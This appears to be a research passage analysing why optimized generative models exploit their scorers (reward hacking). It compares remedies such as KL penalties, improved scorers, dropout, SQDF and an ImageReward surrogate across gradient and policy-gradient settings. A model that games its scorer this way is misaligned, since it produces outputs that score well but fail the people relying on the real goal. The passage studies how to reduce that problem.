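Several remedies reduce exploitation both with and without gradient access to the scorer. A KL penalty kept proteins close to their target shapes when DRAKES backpropagated through its scorer, and it protected image quality and mathematical accuracy under GRPO. Improved scorers have also helped in both settings. This suggests that scorer error and optimization pressure are the main causes of exploitation.

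If a remedy helps optimizers both with and without gradient access, it doesn't follow that the two kinds do equal damage to begin with. To isolate the gradient's contribution, a study would have to apply the same remedy to both and compare how much damage it prevents at equal scores.

Interventions on the gradient itself have given weaker results. Dropout probably made the gradient much noisier but didn't prevent collapse. SQDF preserved prompt fidelity and variety while still using gradients, so good results don't require giving up the gradient. The surrogate for ImageReward is the remedy most likely to have worked by blocking the scorer's gradient, but it also weakened the optimization, which could explain its effect instead. A policy-gradient run against ImageReward would help separate these explanations. If it reached the same score as the direct-gradient run without producing the high-frequency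 noise, the gradient would be a much more plausible cause.
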